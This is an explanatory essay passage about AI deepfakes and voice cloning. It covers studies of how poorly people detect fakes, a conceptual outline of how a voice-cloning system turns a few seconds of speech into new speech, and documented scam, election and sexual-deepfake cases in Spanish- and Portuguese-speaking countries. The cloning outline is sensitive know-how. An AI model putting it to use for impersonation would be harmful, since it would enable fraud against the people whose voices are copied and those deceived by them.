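The answer resembles a deepfake because it attributes to a real person words he did not write, but Santana arranged it himself, which makes it closer to ghostwriting. Its claims about AI were broadly true, and only the authorship was false, which he corrected four questions later.

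### What one unnoticed answer can prove

The trick shows that a reader who has no reason to suspect a machine may not look for one, but it is much weaker evidence for the accompanying prediction. Santana didn't name the model or say how many attempts it took or whether he edited the result. He also picked the question, and nobody counted how many readers noticed.

A proper test would mix human and AI answers and record how often readers mistake each kind for the other. Suppose an AI wrote two of 20 answers. A reader who calls every answer human is right 90% of the time but catches neither AI answer. In a larger test, a reader who flags 60% of the AI answers and 55% of the human ones can barely tell them apart. AI text is indistinguishable from human writing, for a given group of readers, if they flag both equally often.

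Researchers have run many tests like this. *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, with a margin of error that included 50%, the score for guessing. Accuracy was 52% for text, 57% for video and 62% for audio, but the margins were wide (roughly 37% to 66% for text), so this ranking is not reliable. The low scores fit Santana's prediction, and the generators tested are now at least two years old.

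### His views on misuse, ethics and regulation

Later in the same interview, Santana called ethics a fundamental part of developing AI and said that algorithms should respect people's rights and dignity. He said that, as with any disruptive technology, people had to consider the threats as well as the opportunities. He quoted Spider-Man on great power and great responsibility, and said that this responsibility requires well-defined ethical frameworks that everyone now involved in AI, including himself, agrees to accept.

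The only threat he specified was bias, the subject of his previous answer. He did not mention deception, although he had just demonstrated it. He also said that ethically correct algorithms would guarantee that AI benefits everyone. That claim is too strong, because a swindler can still use an unbiased voice generator to read out a script. Swindlers won't adopt an ethical framework, but the companies that supply the models and sell the advertising might, so his proposal is more useful for them.

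Beyond this, no interview or article has come to light in which Santana gives his own view of deepfakes, voice cloning, misinformation or AI law, though his videos may well discuss them. The closest is a November 2025 podcast episode in which he was a guest of DaSCI, an Andalusian research institute for data science and AI. The notes to DaSCI's *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025) include the question of whether people will be able to detect deepfakes in future or whether open-source models will make it a lost battle. Another question is why the European Union's AI Act "has become obsolete" in the face of generative AI, which assumes that it has. These are the programme's questions, and the notes don't include his answers.

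In September 2026, speaking about AI in general, he told Górriz that people are poor at predicting the future but good at adapting, and quickly make a novelty part of everyday life. With fakes, people could adapt by learning to doubt suspicious clips, but they could also start doubting genuine ones.

### How voice cloning works

Voice cloning produces new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. In 2022, Santana named the film *Her* and "Be Right Back", an episode of the series *Black Mirror*, as believable portrayals of AI. In the episode, a woman talks to a machine that imitates her dead partner's voice. Santana was interested in the emotional bond. He expected relationships between people and voice assistants to grow closer, and did not discuss the imitation.

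A few seconds of recordings can be enough to clone a voice, according to Medrano Figueroa. One common design uses three networks, which developers train beforehand on recordings of many people:

1. A speaker encoder turns the sample into a short list of numbers. Its training brings the lists for two clips of the same person closer together, whatever the person is saying, and pushes the lists for different people apart. The list therefore comes to describe the voice and not the words.
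2. A synthesiser takes this list and a written script, and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch from moment to moment. It learns from recordings with transcripts, so there is always a real spectrogram to compare with its own.
3. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into a sound wave.

In symbols, the fake is

speech = Vocoder(Synth(script, Enc(sample))).

Three seconds of sound at 16,000 measurements a second make 48,000 numbers, which the encoder may reduce to 256. A sample this short cannot contain every sound in Spanish, but it doesn't need to, because the networks have already learned how voices vary. The sample only has to show where the new voice fits within that variation. The system uses what it learned from other speakers to fill in whatever the sample leaves out, such as how the person says a rare word.

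Some newer systems cut compressed sound into tokens and continue the sample much as a language model continues a text. A related method, voice conversion, changes the voice in an actor's performance but keeps the words and timing, roughly as a face swap changes the face in a picture.

### Scams in Spanish and Portuguese

Scammers have used cloned voices on a large scale. *Spanish-language ads amplify scams using audio deepfakes of public figures* (2024), an investigation by DFRLab, which studies online manipulation, examined 27 pages that paid for advertisements on Facebook, Instagram and Messenger between August 2023 and January 2024. The advertisements showed presidents, journalists and businessmen apparently recommending an investment platform, often presented as a government programme. The advertisements promised quick returns with a 95% chance of success. Anyone who clicked was asked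 for a name and email address, and a supposed adviser then guided them through a first payment, usually of at least 250 dollars or euros.

Two of the videos used real interviews with the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, on the public broadcaster TVE, one of them nearly two years old. The scammers kept the footage and replaced the audio. They also adapted the script for other countries, changing the currency and the president. The versions for Spain, Ecuador and Peru had 536, 601 and 585 words, but they made the same claims sentence by sentence.

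The fake voices had revealing faults. A fake Dina Boluarte, Peru's president, said "cien mil" (a hundred thousand) with the lisped *c* of Castilian Spanish. A fake Elon Musk spoke Spanish but switched to English at the words "Tesla Model 3", the car he was promising investors. One would expect such errors from a system that copies the sound of a voice from a sample but takes its pronunciation from other speakers, although DFRLab could not establish which software the swindlers used.

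DFRLab documented the method of the fraud better than the damage. It gave no total for the money lost and could not identify the people responsible. The case also shows a difficulty with Santana's ethical frameworks, because a company can accept a rule and still fail to enforce it. The advertising system had fields for naming who paid for an advertisement and who benefited, and the swindlers typed random characters into them. Meta removed many of the advertisements, but the owners of the pages were still running campaigns when DFRLab published its findings.

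El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, describes a similar case in which swindlers took a real interview with the footballer Lionel Messi, gave both him and the presenter new voices, and turned the conversation into an advertisement. The newspaper also quotes an estimate that deepfake scams cost 1.1 billion dollars worldwide in 2025, but the estimate comes from a cybersecurity company, which has an interest in a high figure. In Brazil, someone cloned the likeness of a doctor, Hélio Brasileiro, for YouTube videos that gave older viewers false medical advice. Police in São Paulo opened investigations, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Impersonate Doctor, Spread Harmful Medical Misinformation to Elderly* (2026), whose summary of the case is written by AI.

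Scams also made up 26.7% of the AI-generated disinformation that fact-checkers detected in Latin America in 2024, according to *Reporte INTELIGENCIA ARTIFICIAL 2025* (2025) by the Argentine fact-checking organisation Chequeado. Most of these scams concerned money, and health was the second most common subject.

### Is detection a lost battle?

Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, spent two decades exposing manipulated images and video. In June 2026 he admitted that he could no longer tell real videos from AI-generated ones. Pastor (2026) reported this in *El mayor experto del mundo en identificar deepfakes tiene un gran problema*, drawing on an account in The New York Times. Farid said the traditional methods had stopped working. He has left Silicon Valley for a farm in Vermont, where he works with wood.

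His admission is stronger evidence than an ordinary viewer's would be, because he had forensic tools. But it is one expert's judgement and not an experiment, so it has no error rate. It also concerns only analysis of the video itself, and there are other ways to expose a fake. DFRLab exposed the Sánchez videos by searching for matching images until it found the original broadcasts. It did this by hand because it lacked trustworthy tools for identifying deepfakes.

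In *Deepfakes and Fact-Checking* (García-Marín, Noain-Sánchez and Salvat-Martinrey, 2026), Spanish fact-checkers point out that a video generated from scratch by AI has no original to find and that its source is hard to trace. As generators improve, they need less real footage and leave fewer visual flaws, so searching for an original and looking for flaws both become less effective.

Open-source models, which came up in a question on the podcast, make detection harder. A company that runs a video generator on its own computers can put a hidden mark in every video the generator makes. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can switch the mark off and keep using that copy whatever the developer decides later. Detection may still work well against careless forgers, who are probably numerous, but fail against careful ones.

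YouTube, where Santana publishes, already automatically labels videos that make "significant" use of AI and is considering a detector for cloned voices, according to *YouTube estudia desmonetizar la música con IA e introducir un detector* (Pérez, 2026). A general AI label shows how a video was made, but not whether it is deceptive. It could appear on both a lecture dubbed with the speaker's consent and the cloned doctor's false advice. A voice detector could be more useful because it addresses impersonation directly.

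### How much harm do fakes do?

During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, a doctored edition of *Jornal Nacional*, the country's best-known television news programme, changed which candidate was leading in an opinion poll. Pesquisa FAPESP (2023), a Brazilian science magazine, notes that such a fake was not very difficult to expose because the original broadcast was easy to find. Four years later, the technique was far more common. Verificado, a Mexican fact-checking organisation, reports in *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026) that the most frequent use of AI in the 2026 campaign was to make deepfakes of false endorsements, which drew millions of views.

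The number of views, however, doesn't measure how many votes a fake changes. To change a vote, it has to reach someone who is undecided, convince them and matter enough to alter their choice. Suppose a million people see a clip, 10% of them are undecided, 20% of those believe it and 5% of the believers change their vote. The clip then changes 1,000 votes. If a more realistic version doubles the share who believe it, the number rises to 2,000. If the original version reaches ten times as many people, it rises to 10,000. These percentages are invented, but they show why distribution can matter more than realism.

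García-Marín and colleagues found a similar view when they interviewed 11 fact-checkers and five university researchers in Spain between February and June 2025. The interviewees did not regard AI as the main source of disinformation. One said that it was still cheaper to spread a real video out of context than to make one with AI. The same interviewee, citing the European Digital Media Observatory, put AI-generated hoaxes at about 5% to 10% of verifications, up from 1% or less a few years before. Crude edits, or "cheapfakes", already worked, so there was little reason to make anything more elaborate.

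This is good evidence that the flood many people had predicted had not arrived by mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about late 2026, because video generators have improved a great deal and one interviewee was already worried by Google's Veo 3. The distinction between cheapfakes and sophisticated fakes is also less clear than it sounds. One fact-checker's examples of cheapfakes included videos with slightly altered lips and a cloned voice, much like what DFRLab found. A share of verifications measures how often fakes turn up but doesn't measure how much each one harms its victims.

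Fraud can succeed without persuading many people. If a million people see an advertisement and only one in 10,000 pays 250 dollars, the swindler takes 25,000 dollars from 100 victims. A fake meant to sway an election would almost never matter at that success rate. The swindler can also pay an advertising system to distribute the fake rather than hope it spreads by itself.

A woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake suffers humiliation and intimidation even if every viewer knows that it is fake. The sceptical argument about persuasion therefore does not apply to this harm, although distribution still affects its extent. An investigation reported in El País' *De Sheinbaum a Meloni* (2026) found that at least 46 women in the European Parliament, one in six, have appeared in sexual deepfakes.

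Fakes also help anyone who wants to dismiss a genuine recording, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a minister took a bribe, and then a recording of the bribe appears. If such a recording is 100 times as likely to appear when the bribe happened as when it didn't, the viewer should now be about 96% sure that it happened. If fakes become so common that the ratio falls to five, the viewer should be only about 56% sure, and the minister benefits from that doubt even if the recording is genuine.

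Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether voters respond this way in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022. Participants saw reports of politicians' scandals, and some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation. When the report was in writing, the false denial won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. When the scandal was on video, the denial did not work. People then evidently still trusted video more than a politician's word. The experiments predate Sora and Farid's admission, so they cannot show whether false denials still fail against video.
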